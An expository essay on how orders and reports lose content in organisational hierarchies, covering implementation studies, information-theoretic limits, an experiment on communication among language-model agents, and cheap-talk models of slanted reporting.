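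Tullock built his theory on officials who seek promotion, but this argument holds even if officials aren't selfish. His remedy also follows from the formula. According to Coyne, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, Tullock suggested moving decisions down to lower offices, which shortens the chain and simplifies what has to travel along it. Coyne adds that the lower offices must then share the organisation's goals, which is extremely hard to arrange in practice. Tullock also thought that some tasks need more coordination than any hierarchy large enough to do them can achieve. Better-worded orders won't help with those, and he advised against setting up organisations that need perfect coordination to succeed.

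### When the lower tiers know better

Control loss is not always harmful, as the occupation of Iraq illustrates. From May 2003 to June 2004, L. Paul Bremer ran the country's civil administration as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority. He dismissed thousands of members of the former ruling Baath party from government and military posts and banned them from returning. In Coyne's account, Bremer and the policymakers in Washington decided this without consulting people on the ground. The decision deprived the occupation of much of the local knowledge of how the country worked, and it strengthened the insurgency.

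Some American officers, including Major General David Petraeus, defied Bremer's order and set up employment programmes for the dismissed Baathists. By the definition of control loss, this was a clear failure of Bremer's authority, and his organisation saw it that way. But it may have served both men's aim of rebuilding Iraq better than obedience would have. Coyne uses the episode to show how little the officials at the top knew, and full compliance would have put their mistake into full effect.

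An organisation can plan for this loss by leaving detail out of its orders. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) describes how the United States Army added "mission orders" and "commander's intent" to its doctrine after the withdrawal from Vietnam. A commander states the goal, and subordinates have wide freedom in how to reach it. Such an order has few conditions, so by Tullock's reasoning more of it should reach the people who carry it out. But it also gives Downs's self-serving official more room to interpret it, so it suits an organisation whose members already share the goal.

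Researchers disagree about whether choices made at lower levels should count as losses. *The Policy Implementation Process* holds that implementation begins only after earlier decisions have set the goals, which gives a fixed standard for measuring losses. Hupe, Nangia and Hill (2014), in *Studying implementation beyond deficit analysis*, doubt that the standard is fixed. They examined the British policy of educational inclusion and concluded that policy goals "seldom speak for themselves", and that people with different stakes can keep forming a policy while implementing it. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) likewise treats a policy as guidance about what should happen, which solves nothing until people change what they do.

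Both positions can be right about different parts of the same order. The director's order gives a date, and an inspection on 3 June misses it. The order also uses the word "restaurant", but the director may not have decided exactly what that covers, in which case the deputy's interpretation can't contradict the director's intention. Measurements of control loss are therefore most reliable for the definite parts of an order, which probably also lose the least on the way down.

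### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In government, an order often also needs consent from people outside the chain of command. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), probably the best-known study of how public policies fail in practice, follows a programme that needed such consent.

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, committed about $23 million to Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed people, mainly from minority groups. Most of the money was for public works such as an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, whose users were then expected to hire the unemployed. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million. Pressman and Wildavsky stress that the money was available and that the main parties agreed on the aim, so open conflict does not explain the delay.

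Pressman and Wildavsky listed every point in the programme's history at which it could not continue without an agreement. There were 30 of these decision points, and most needed the consent of more than one participant. They called each separate consent a clearance and counted 70 in total. If every clearance has the same chance c of success and none affects any other, the chance of getting all 70 is c^70. At 95 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 49 per cent, so even a programme that almost nobody wants to stop is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. With clearances at 95 per cent, 14 are enough to push the chance below half.

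The calculation resembles Williamson's model of control loss, but a clearance is either granted or refused, while his compliance parameter allows an order to get through in part. If each of the 70 participants agreed but cut 5 per cent of what remained of the programme, it would certainly go ahead, with about 3 per cent of its original content. Real participants sometimes refuse and sometimes agree on conditions.

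### Why programmes get through anyway

Many complicated federal programmes are carried out, although the Pressman-Wildavsky arithmetic implies that almost none would be. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions. She argued that clearances depend on one another and that an official who hears "no" can do something about it. Success is much more likely under these assumptions, and she drew practical advice from them, including persisting, packaging clearances together, starting bandwagons and scaling down the policy.

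Persistence means asking again. If a request succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a second request has the same chance, at least one of the two succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time. Packaging means asking for several consents in one negotiation. The table applies both to 70 clearances in packages of seven, assuming that a package is as easy to win as a single clearance.

| Chance that one request succeeds | All 70, one request each | All 70, up to two requests each | Ten packages of seven, one request each |
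|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 6% | 11% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,600 | 49% | 35% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 60% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 90% |

If each request has a 95 per cent chance of approval, allowing one second request after each refusal turns a programme that is almost certain to fail into one that is likely to succeed. These figures are optimistic, though, because they assume that refusals happen by chance. A second request helps when the first failed because a form was missing or the right person was on holiday, but it does little when the other body refused because the programme goes against its interests, since that body will probably refuse again.

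In a bandwagon, each agreement makes the next more likely. If the risk of refusal starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value after every agreement, the chance of getting all 70 is about 60 per cent. At the extreme, where everyone follows the first participant, it is 95 per cent. Such dependence is plausible in Oakland because the same few bodies had to consent many times, and an agency that has approved a hangar's plans is likely to approve its budget too.

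Dependence can also work against a programme. Tullock described an "organizational patriotism" that leads officials to think their own agency superior. Coyne finds it in the planning for post-war Iraq, where American agencies fought over how to re-establish political authority and no plan clearly won. Among rival agencies, one's approval can be a reason for another to object. Bowen's argument shows that the chance of success can be far higher than 3 per cent, but not that dependence always helps.

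Her last tactic, policy reduction, means asking for less. If the marine terminal needs twenty clearances and the hangar needs ten, dropping the terminal greatly improves the hangar's odds. The programme then counts as a success even though the terminal's jobs are lost. An official who does this for good reasons has still given up part of what the top intended in order to save the rest, so a study that records only whether programmes went ahead will miss some of the control loss.

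Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and found that its result depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. For an even chance of winning all 70 clearances, each needs a 99.0 per cent chance of success, and for a 90 per cent chance overall, each needs about 99.85 per cent. A difference of one or two percentage points in a number that nobody has measured can therefore largely determine whether the model predicts failure or near-certain success. Alexander also suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which would make independence the wrong starting assumption as well as an unrealistic one.

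The number of clearances still affects how long the process takes. Seventy consecutive clearances of three weeks each take about four years, even if all are granted.

### What the measurements show

In the survey of 215 departments, control over output passed down the levels far better than control over behaviour, which fits Tullock's claim about complexity. "Inspect 600 restaurants by June" is a single condition, but "Inspect them the way an anxious parent would" can't be reduced to a short list, and each manager will interpret it differently.

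This pattern alone can't show whether managers were garbling instructions or adapting to local conditions. A comparison between departments that do the same work under different superiors would help, because the shared work should make their supervision similar if managers are adapting sensibly, but not if they are garbling instructions. The success of output control is also limited, because inspectors can meet a target of 600 inspections by visiting 600 empty dining rooms.

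Daniel Carpenter (1996) measured a different kind of loss, delay, in his study of how budgets control federal regulatory agencies. A budget cut leaves an agency with less money and also signals how vigorously elected politicians want it to regulate. Carpenter found that an agency's tiers slow its response to such signals.

An invented example shows how tiers can have this effect. Suppose a budget cut arrives, and officials can't yet tell whether it will last. Each year, every tier closes half the gap between what it is doing and what the tier above is now doing. With one handoff, the lower tier has made half of the change after a year and three quarters after two. With four handoffs, the bottom tier needs four years to get halfway. If a new Congress restores the money after two years, the bottom tier will have made only 19 per cent of the change.

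Honest officials would behave this way too, since a manager who reorganises after every passing cut wastes a lot of effort. So would the officials Downs calls conservers, who value security and convenience and resist change because they might lose what they have. Dunleavy expects a delay for another reason. Senior officials are likely to learn about changes outside the agency before their juniors do, so lower ranks may keep the attitudes of an earlier period and behave as if the agency were still growing after cutbacks have begun. He does not test this prediction.

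### Orders that survived in the Forest Service

Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) describes an agency whose lowest tier largely did what the leadership wanted. The United States Forest Service had four tiers: the chief's office in Washington, regional foresters, the supervisors of individual national forests, and nearly 800 district rangers who dealt with loggers, ranchers and campers. Kaufman reached this finding through a close study of five ranger districts. He had expected the agency to fragment, because rangers worked far from their superiors, on very different land, among neighbours who wanted favours.

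One reason was that the Service made many of the rangers' decisions in advance. A manual of several volumes set out what rangers could, must and must not do. A ranger could approve a small timber sale alone but had to send a large one up to a superior. Work plans and budgets fixed how much time and money went to each kind of task. The manual, plans and budgets reduced the honest kind of loss, because they settled questions that the deputy and the inspector in the fire-exit example had to decide for themselves.

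The Service also made departures easy to detect. Rangers kept daily diaries of how they spent their time and sent in regular reports. Inspectors from the higher tiers visited the districts and compared what they saw on the ground with the paperwork. Members of the public could appeal a ranger's decision to his superiors, who then received information that had not come through the ranger. Downs argues that channels like these look wasteful but are necessary, because without them top officials can't judge how much the official channels distort information.

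Inspection can't catch everything, and Kaufman attributes much of the rangers' compliance to their own willingness to conform. The Service recruited mostly forestry school graduates, who had already absorbed a professional view of how to manage a forest. It trained them further and moved them often, so that they became attached to the Service rather than to one valley and its ranchers. Rangers came to share the Service's goals, and they felt independent while doing what headquarters would have told them to do. A short instruction could work because rangers had years of shared training to fill its gaps, whereas a subagent has little to draw on beyond its brief and a few standing files.

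Downs's theory fits this account. He says bureaus try to make their members' goals more alike through selective recruitment, indoctrination and ideology, and prefer recruitment and ideology because changing people's deeper goals is risky and expensive. The Service did not have to change its recruits much.

Kaufman's evidence is limited because he judged conformity by observation and interviews in five districts and did not quantify it. All the devices operated at once, so we can't tell from his study whether the manual, the inspections or the recruiting mattered most, or whether the agency could have dropped one of them. Rangers who had learned to agree with headquarters may have been slower than Petraeus was in Iraq to notice when headquarters was wrong. The Forest Service could also hire from schools full of people who already wanted to look after forests, whereas an office that issues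 restaurant licences has no comparable supply of recruits.

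## What reports lose to compression and limited attention

A ranger's diary gave his supervisor a detailed picture of one district, but the head of the Forest Service could not read all of the nearly 800 diaries. Before the information reached Washington, somebody had to shorten it and decide what to leave out.

### How much reaches the top

Suppose a hierarchy has seven tiers and each tier below the head passes on half of the information it has. After six handoffs, the head gets (1/2)^6, or 1/64, of what the bottom tier observed.

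That loss comes mostly from the limit on how much the head can read, rather than from the six handoffs. Suppose the span of control is four, so the bottom tier has 4,096 people, and each observes enough to fill one page. The head then receives 64 pages. Without middle tiers, the head could still read only 64 pages, which would leave each of the 4,096 people about eight words. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), a short note on attention, repeats Downs's point that the more people an official hears from in a given period, the shorter their messages have to be.

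Middle tiers change who decides what to leave out of a report, and how much that person knows. An inspector who finds one jammed door and can report only eight words has no reason to mention the make of the lock. A chief who reads four reports of jammed doors, all with the same lock, can pass on that pattern and drop the rest. But six people then cut the information in turn, and each can choose only from what the previous person kept.

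### Short reports that lose nothing

The head may not need the other 63 parts. Suppose the safety director has to decide how many locksmiths to hire, and the answer depends only on how many exits are blocked. Inspectors fill in one page for each of 600 restaurants. Each inspector reports how many exits are blocked, the chiefs add the counts, and the director receives the total. Nearly all the text is gone, but the director can decide just as well as someone who had read all 600 pages.

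A report like this is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the evidence that bears on the decision. Write Y for the unknown fact that the decision depends on, U for the evidence and T for the report. T is sufficient if

Pr(Y | T) = Pr(Y | U)

whatever the evidence turns out to be. Someone who has read the report could then not improve their estimate of Y by going back to the evidence.

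A report that is sufficient for one decision can be useless for another. The director cannot tell from the total whether one landlord owns most of the blocked exits. The inspectors wrote down the addresses, but the chiefs had no reason to pass them on.

Small choices of format also affect what reports lose. Suppose one district finds 5 blocked exits in 50 restaurants and another finds 60 in 200. If the chiefs report rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the director will probably average them and get 20 per cent. The true rate is 26 per cent. Adding one number to each report, the count of restaurants, would make the two reports sufficient to calculate it.

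Votes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose nine inspectors, in three groups of three, vote on whether a new type of door is safe, and each group's chief reports only the majority view. If two inspectors approve in the first group, two in the second and none in the third, the director learns that two of the three groups approve, although five of the nine inspectors object. With 27 inspectors and another level of grouping, 8 approvals can be enough for a majority at the top. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models a structure of this kind, in which each block of members returns a single sign. The chiefs could prevent the error by reporting counts, such as "2 of 3", instead of "yes" or "no".

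*The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (2022) proposes a general rule that each level should pass on the most relevant information that fits within the attention of the managers at the next level. The rule is sensible, but a sender can follow it only by knowing what will be relevant several tiers up, and often has to guess. The paper also recommends channels that skip levels, so that information a middle manager has wrongly filtered out can still reach the top.

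### Conclusions without the evidence

Most summaries replace a body of evidence with inferences drawn from it. James March and Herbert Simon named this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958).

For example, an inspector writes that a freezer partly blocks an exit, that about 70 centimetres are clear, and that the manager promised to move it by evening. The district chief decides that people could get out and writes "passable". That word leaves out the reasons for doubt, so the director can't tell whether the exit is clear or partly blocked by a freezer that the manager has promised to move.

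March and Simon pointed out that the receiver of such a message can do little to judge whether it is right, and mostly has to rely on his trust in the sender. Whoever absorbs the uncertainty therefore gains influence over the decision. The chief has in effect decided that the restaurant may stay open, although that is officially the director's job.

Doubt left out of individual reports can add up. Suppose three district chiefs each think they have an 80 per cent chance of finishing their inspections by June. Nobody lies or tries to look good, but each chief reasonably shortens this to "we will finish by June", and the deputy who reads the three reports tells the director that the programme is on schedule. If the districts' delays are independent, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

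Downs compressed his own theory in a similar way. The theory filled a book of about 180,000 words, later published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), but his 1964 paper had room for only 1,500 words on its applications. He used them for a list of hypotheses "denuded of all explanatory material", so readers have to accept the hypotheses on trust or find the book.

Some meaning also disappears when an expert puts a finding into ordinary language. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* recounts how a record snowstorm was described to students in Louisiana, who had seen real snow once, as a "hurricane with snow". The phrase conveyed how serious the storm was, but someone who heard it second-hand might conclude that a blizzard is a kind of hurricane. The technical description would have been more precise but less clear to the students. A puzzled listener can ask for clarification in a conversation,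 but in a bureaucracy the question has to travel down through the formal structure and the answer back up, so people ask less often.

### What later tiers cannot recover

Once a tier has dropped something that matters, can a clever person further up put it back? Information theory gives an answer called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the fact that matters and U the evidence about it. The first official writes a report M₁ from U, and the second writes a report M₂ from M₁ and nothing else. The mutual information I(Y; M) measures how much, on average, reading M reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

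I(Y; M₂) ≤ I(Y; M₁) ≤ I(Y; U)

so no report can contain more information about Y than the report or evidence it came from.

The proof takes a few lines. The information that both reports together give about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y; M₁, M₂) = I(Y; M₁) + I(Y; M₂ | M₁) = I(Y; M₂) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂)

The term I(Y; M₂ | M₁) is what the second report adds for someone who has already read the first. It is zero, because the second official had only the first report to work from. Therefore

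I(Y; M₂) = I(Y; M₁) − I(Y; M₁ | M₂)

The last term can't be negative. It is zero exactly when the second report is a sufficient report of the first, so even a long chain loses nothing if every summary in it is sufficient.

When summaries aren't sufficient, reports can lose information faster than they lose accuracy. Suppose an exit is equally likely to be blocked or clear, and at each handoff there is a 10 per cent chance that someone swaps the two by honest mistake. A report that settled the question would contain one bit of information.

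| Handoffs | Chance that the report is right | Information about the exit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 63% | 0.05 |

After six handoffs, the report is still right more often than not, but contains only a twentieth of the information the inspector had.

As with garbled orders, a second source can repair the damage, because the inequality applies only when each person has nothing but the previous message. Nobody can work out from the word "passable" alone that there was a freezer, but a director can find out by opening the inspector's original form.

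The inequality also does not account for how easy a report is to use. A total contains less information than the 600 forms behind it, but a director with ten minutes will make a better decision with the total. Leaving out information can help people with limited attention, as long as somebody chooses the right things to leave out.

### Why organisations accept the loss

Economists in the 1990s studied organisations as networks of people who process information, and asked which arrangement would be fastest or cheapest. Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models managers roughly as adding machines that can each take in one figure, or one subtotal from a colleague, per unit of time.

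Suppose the organisation needs the sum of 1,000 figures and each addition takes a minute. One person needs 1,000 minutes. If ten people add 100 figures each and an eleventh adds their subtotals, the total is ready in 110 minutes. With 100 people adding ten figures each, ten people adding their subtotals and one at the top, it takes 30 minutes. The extra tier requires 100 more people and saves 80 minutes. Radner also found that the fastest networks are not neat pyramids. Here the person at the top sits idle while the others work, so it would be quicker to give that person some raw figures too.

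Nothing is lost in Radner's additions, because a sum of subtotals equals the sum of the original figures. The tiers take time and add wages, but they don't change the total. Most reports can't be combined without loss. No rule combines 100 descriptions of fire exits into one description that is as good as the originals, so an organisation that uses tiers to save time on such material also loses some of the content.

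Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) models a firm whose members need time to absorb information. People who often handle one type of information get faster at it, which is a reason to divide the work among specialists. But the specialists then have to read one another's reports, which also takes time. Adding people helps the firm only while specialising saves more time than reading the reports takes. There would be little point in having specialists if their reports took as long to read as the material behind them, so such a firm depends on compression.

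Delay also limits how large a hierarchy can grow. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* models offices that allocate resources while conditions keep changing. The hierarchy can grow larger if offices inside it make some of the decisions. But information still becomes outdated as it travels up, so in a large enough hierarchy the top office costs more to run than its work is worth. The faster the environment changes, the smaller the best hierarchy is.

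For a hierarchy of a given depth, *The Phases of Hierarchy* adds up the administrative cost of the layers, a penalty for the weakening of signals that pass through them, and a penalty for loss of control, using weights that convert all three to the same units. The best depth depends on the weights, which each organisation would have to estimate for itself. Econlib describes the same trade-off, in which a larger bureaucracy of experts gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so in theory it has a best size.

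Loss by compression is therefore partly a choice, at least in these models, because an organisation that lost no information would have to stay small or wait a long time for answers.

### Honest reports that carry nothing

It is hard to measure how much of an organisation's loss comes from honest compression, because nobody knows what a perfect report would have achieved. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, avoided this problem by giving groups of language-model agents invented tasks whose perfect answers they could calculate themselves.

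In one of them, a customer has ordered a part with one of two types of connector, and a warehouse has sent a part. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse sent. Both types are equally likely. Each agent reports the probability that the part fits. The first agent doesn't know which type the warehouse sent, so it honestly answers 50 per cent whichever type the customer ordered. The second agent also answers 50 per cent, because it doesn't know which type the customer ordered. Together the agents have enough information to tell whether the part fits, but someone who reads only their two reports still sees a 50 per cent chance.

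Both reports are true and neither agent has anything to hide, but the format of the reports loses information. A probability is a short, useful summary of what one agent believes. The decision, however, depends on how the two pieces of evidence fit together, which neither agent's belief includes.

Chu and Shen define the reporting loss to measure this. They score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who said 50 per cent scores ln 2, or about 0.693, and one who was nearly certain and wrong scores very badly. Let Y be the outcome, S the information that all the agents share, U their private evidence, and P* the probabilities they would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own part of U. The lowest average loss that anyone can achieve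 with some information is the uncertainty that remains about Y, written H. The reporting loss is the difference between the best forecast from the reports and the best forecast from the evidence:

Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The right-hand side is the information the evidence would still add for someone who has read all the reports. It is zero when the reports are sufficient. In the connector task it is ln 2, which is all the information there was.

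Honest probabilities are sometimes sufficient. In another task, three agents watch a machine that may be faulty. All three see a shared inspection, and each has a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the inspection puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1, two sensors indicate a fault and the third doesn't. The first two agents should report 87.5 per cent and the third about 56 per cent. Averaging the reports gives 77 per cent. Multiplying their odds gives 98 per cent, because each report includes the inspection and the calculation counts it three times. The correct rule multiplies the odds and then divides twice by the odds from the inspection, which gives 87.5 per cent, exactly what someone with all the evidence would conclude. With n agents, the rule is

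log odds from all the evidence = sum of the agents' log odds − (n − 1) × log odds from the shared information

It works when the agents' private errors are independent of one another. A manager would also need it if three subordinates had based their views partly on the same newspaper article.

The agents were small open-weight models. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the third was a smaller Gemma model from Google. On the machine task, the reports from both Qwen models gave the right answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings when combined by the correct rule.

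A harder version of the connector task added capacity and temperature ratings. A part fits if its connector matches and both ratings meet the customer's requirements. Pooling the agents' probabilities by the same rule gave 44 correct answers out of 60. Forwarding the specifications to a model that made the decision gave 60 out of 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the format, not from the senders' mistakes.

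Even 44 out of 60 overstates how useful the probability reports were. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations fit, so answering "no" every time would be right in 46 of 64 cases, or 72 per cent. The pooled reports were right in 73 per cent. They carried some information, since the pooled probabilities were better than a constant forecast, but they rarely changed the answer.

Chu and Shen also tested whether the formula predicts the size of the damage. They built nine versions of a sensor task in which the calculated reporting loss ranged from 0 to 0.693. For the larger Qwen model, the gap between pooling probabilities and reading all the facts differed from the calculated loss by at most 0.020 in every version. The smaller Qwen model was much further off because it often misjudged its own probabilities and sometimes gave unusable answers.

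### Asking first

Forwarding facts instead of judgements makes reports long again unless the sender knows which facts matter. Chu and Shen studied this with a lookup task in which one agent holds a manual listing whether the machine needs service for each error code, and another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with a 64-entry manual writes first, its message must cover all 64 entries to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent writes first, it can name the code in six bits and get the answer in one.

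They ran the task on 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and limited messages to 64 tokens. When the agent with the code wrote first, both Qwen models got all 100 answers right. When a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing the code, both got 74 right. The message included the needed entry in only 29 cases, and in the rest the model had to guess. Its guesses were somewhat better than chance, perhaps because exactly half the entries in every manual called for service, so the entries it could see were a clue to the others.

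The advantage of asking first depended on how much space the facts took up. When the sender already knew the code, both methods scored 100. When Chu and Shen packed the manual into a compact code, its 16 or 64 entries fitted within 64 tokens, and the model answered all 50 sampled cases without anyone asking a question. The larger Qwen model used about 12,200 tokens of computation per case when the agents exchanged a question and a reply, and about 4,700 when it only read a message. A superior who asks precise questions spends less time reading, but the exchange itself takes time and work.

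Asking first also works only if the superior knows what to ask. The director who wants a count of blocked exits can ask for one, but nobody would think to ask about the make of a lock until someone noticed that the same lock kept jamming.

An overly strict length limit can cause the same kind of loss. In one version of the parts task, agents wrote in turn, and the software divided the 64 tokens among them. The first agent's three relevant facts would have fit in 19 of its 21 tokens, but a planning guide limited it to two facts. The temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger model's 60 transcripts. That model got seven cases wrong, and in all seven the final reader lacked a fact it needed. The model answered all seven correctly when given the complete facts.

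Human groups have a related weakness that doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest. In experiments that began in the 1980s, people in a group spent more time discussing what they all knew than what only one of them knew, and so missed the right decision when it depended on pooling their knowledge. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a benchmark that tests language models in the same way. Across 15 models, groups with the evidence divided among them were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while a single model with all the evidence was right 80.7 per cent.

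### Complete messages that readers misuse

Even a complete message can fail if the reader can't process all of it. Chu and Shen gave the larger Qwen model a manual with 1,024 entries in compact code. The manual and question fitted within 256 tokens, so nothing was missing, yet the model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When another agent sent it just the relevant entry, it answered all 25 correctly.

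They then repeated the test with the same messages but raised the reader's reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, and it got all 25 right. The sample is small, with three errors in 25 cases the first time, but almost nothing else changed in the repeat. The errors therefore fairly clearly came from the limit on the reader's effort, which is similar to the limit on an official who has five minutes to read a complete file.

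These were small models working on artificial puzzles, and software copied the facts from sender to reader, so the agents could not garble them. The reporting loss would limit a far more capable model just as much, because it comes from what the reports contain. Failures of reading and selection depend on the model, and more capable models may make fewer of them. The results also cover only one step, from the agents with the evidence to the reader that decides. A further tier that saw only the messages could not have recovered what they left out, by the data processing inequality.

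The models differed greatly in how reliably they asked. The Gemma model's agent left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. With this model, asking first scored 35 out of 50, compared with 37 for the fixed rule. The reader answered correctly in all 16 exchanges in which it received both the code and the right row.

The smaller Qwen model left out the code less often, but its reader was overconfident when the code was missing. In the tests where agents wrote in turn, the reader made 18 errors, all in cases where the code never arrived. Without the code, it could not identify which entry mattered and should have given a probability close to 50 per cent, but in 17 of the 18 cases it gave 0 or 1.

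## How subordinates slant what they report upward

The agents in Chu and Shen's tasks had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, but a district chief reporting on fire exits often has a reason to mislead his director, who also decides whether to promote him and how many inspectors to give him next year.

### What a subordinate gains from a slanted report

Downs makes this dependence part of his definition of a bureau. Its members live mainly on their salaries and depend on their superiors, rather than an outside electorate, for promotion. A bureau also sells nothing on a market, so its head has no profit figure to check subordinates' claims against.

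A district chief can slant a report without lying. Suppose his inspectors visited 200 restaurants, more than in any other district, and found nine blocked exits. If he opens the report with the 200 visits and mentions the blocked exits in the middle, the director may conclude that his district is the best run in the city.

Subordinates hide different things depending on what they want. Besides climbers, zealots and conservers, Downs describes advocates, who judge fairly between proposals inside their own organisation but side with it against outsiders. An advocate might report candidly to his director and then help her hide the same faults from the mayor. Downs also says that top officials value personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates, because every top official has to do things that would be extremely embarrassing if the public found out. People chosen for their discretion are probably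 less likely than others to put a superior's mistakes in writing.

Slanted reports can understate what a unit is able to do. Stockfisch's (1976) study of the US Defense Department, *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, starts from the fact that subordinates know their superiors will use reports to set goals, judge subordinates against those goals and allocate resources. A unit that admits to spare capacity can expect a harder target, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Superiors expect this and respond with impossible targets or more auditors. The units can then manipulate the more detailed figures that the auditors want, so tighter control can make the problem worse.

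Stockfisch also points out that even an honest subordinate can't list everything that might go wrong, such as equipment breaking down or workers falling ill, because the list would be too long for superiors to use. This makes slant easier to hide, since a superior can't easily tell a prudent allowance for breakdowns from a concealed reserve.

Subordinates tend to report good news when their superiors want it. *what boss wants to hear* (2018), a post on the social theory blog Understanding Society, recounts how Mao was certain that collective farms would far outproduce private ones. After collectivisation, party officials in many provinces reported inflated grain figures throughout 1958 and 1959. The central state moved resources out of agriculture, and the famine that followed caused at least twenty million excess deaths. The false figures matched what Mao already believed, which fits Downs's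 hypothesis about over-optimism at the top.

Ordinary agencies show a milder version of the gap. When researchers asked members of one agency about nine tools for managing by results, the top levels were consistently more optimistic than the lower ones, often by a wide margin. In interviews afterwards, members blamed spin from below, but also isolation at the top, poor communication and cynicism at the bottom, so the gap doesn't measure slant alone. Some people at the bottom may have been too pessimistic.

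### Why a sceptical superior cannot undo the slant

A director who knows that her chiefs overrate their districts can't simply mark their reports down, because the chiefs would expect it. If every chief added ten points and she subtracted ten to get the true score, they would add twenty.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this contest. A sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Under standard assumptions, in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

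A numerical example shows why a chief can credibly report a range but not an exact figure. Let a district's true safety be a number θ between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The director hears the chief's report and chooses a rating y. She wants the rating to be accurate, so her loss is (y − θ)². The chief wants it to be b points above θ, so his loss is (y − θ − b)².

Suppose b is 10, and the chief says "poor" when θ is below 30 and "fine" when it is above. The director, who knows this, rates a "poor" district at 15 and a "fine" one at 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A chief whose district is at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he has no preference between the words. A chief at 20 would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "poor" because "fine" would get him a much higher rating than he wants.

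The same reasoning fixes any number of ranges. If the boundaries are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, a chief at a boundary must want a rating halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side, which gives

a(i+1) − a(i) = a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, and N ranges fit between 0 and 100 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 100. The table gives the most detailed reporting possible for several values of b. The director's typical error is the square root of her average loss.

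| Points by which the chief wants the rating inflated | Most ranges he can report | Width of the top range | Director's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 26 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 36 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 53 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 70 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 100 | 28.9 |

Even a small conflict of interest makes reports much less precise. A chief who wants his district rated just one point too high can't credibly report anything finer than seven ranges. The ranges widen toward the end he prefers, so good news is vaguer than bad news, and the most favourable range covers a quarter of the scale. If he wants 25 points or more, his report gives the director no useful information, and the director does as well by rating every district at 50.

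The chief loses too. In this version his average loss is the director's average loss plus b², so before he knows the state of his district, he would commit to full honesty if he could. Once he knows the district is in bad shape, he would rather slant the report.

Downs's account and this model differ on how slant affects the person at the top. The director here is badly informed but not too optimistic on average, because 65 is the correct average for districts between 30 and 100. An over-optimistic head must be discounting reports too little, whether from trust, from lack of time or because the reports match what the head already thinks. Mao's certainty about collective farming would have led him to discount too little. A more suspicious ruler would have avoided over-optimism but still not known how much grain there was.

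### When the report passes through a biased middle tier

Most reports reach the top through people who have interests of their own. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a chain in which every intermediary may try to influence the final decision. In equilibria where nobody acts at random, intermediaries can't improve on direct conversation, their order in the chain makes no difference, and making one of them more biased can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

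The chief who wants ten extra points matches an example in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011). Suppose he reports to the director through a deputy who wants ratings inflated by 80. When the deputy hears "poor", he expects the district to be at about 15 and would like it rated 95, so he changes the word to "fine". The director knows he would do this and so learns nothing from either word.

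A deputy who wants 20 extra points still passes the message on unchanged, although he is twice as biased as the chief. On hearing "poor" he would like a rating of 35, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, so he reports "poor". Ten such deputies in a row would do the same. In these equilibria, slant doesn't compound from tier to tier as the losses in Williamson's model do. A message can pass intact through any number of mildly biased officials, though one with a strong enough bias can destroy it. This result depends on a message so simple that nobody garbles it by accident, whereas in a real chain accidental losses would still accumulate.

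The appendix also has a version in which the chief tells two deputies at once, each with a bias of 80, and both report to the director. If their words disagree, she assumes the worst and rates the district at 0, so neither deputy gains by upgrading "poor" alone, and the original two words get through. The scheme would fail if the deputies agreed to lie together, since she would then rate the district at 65.

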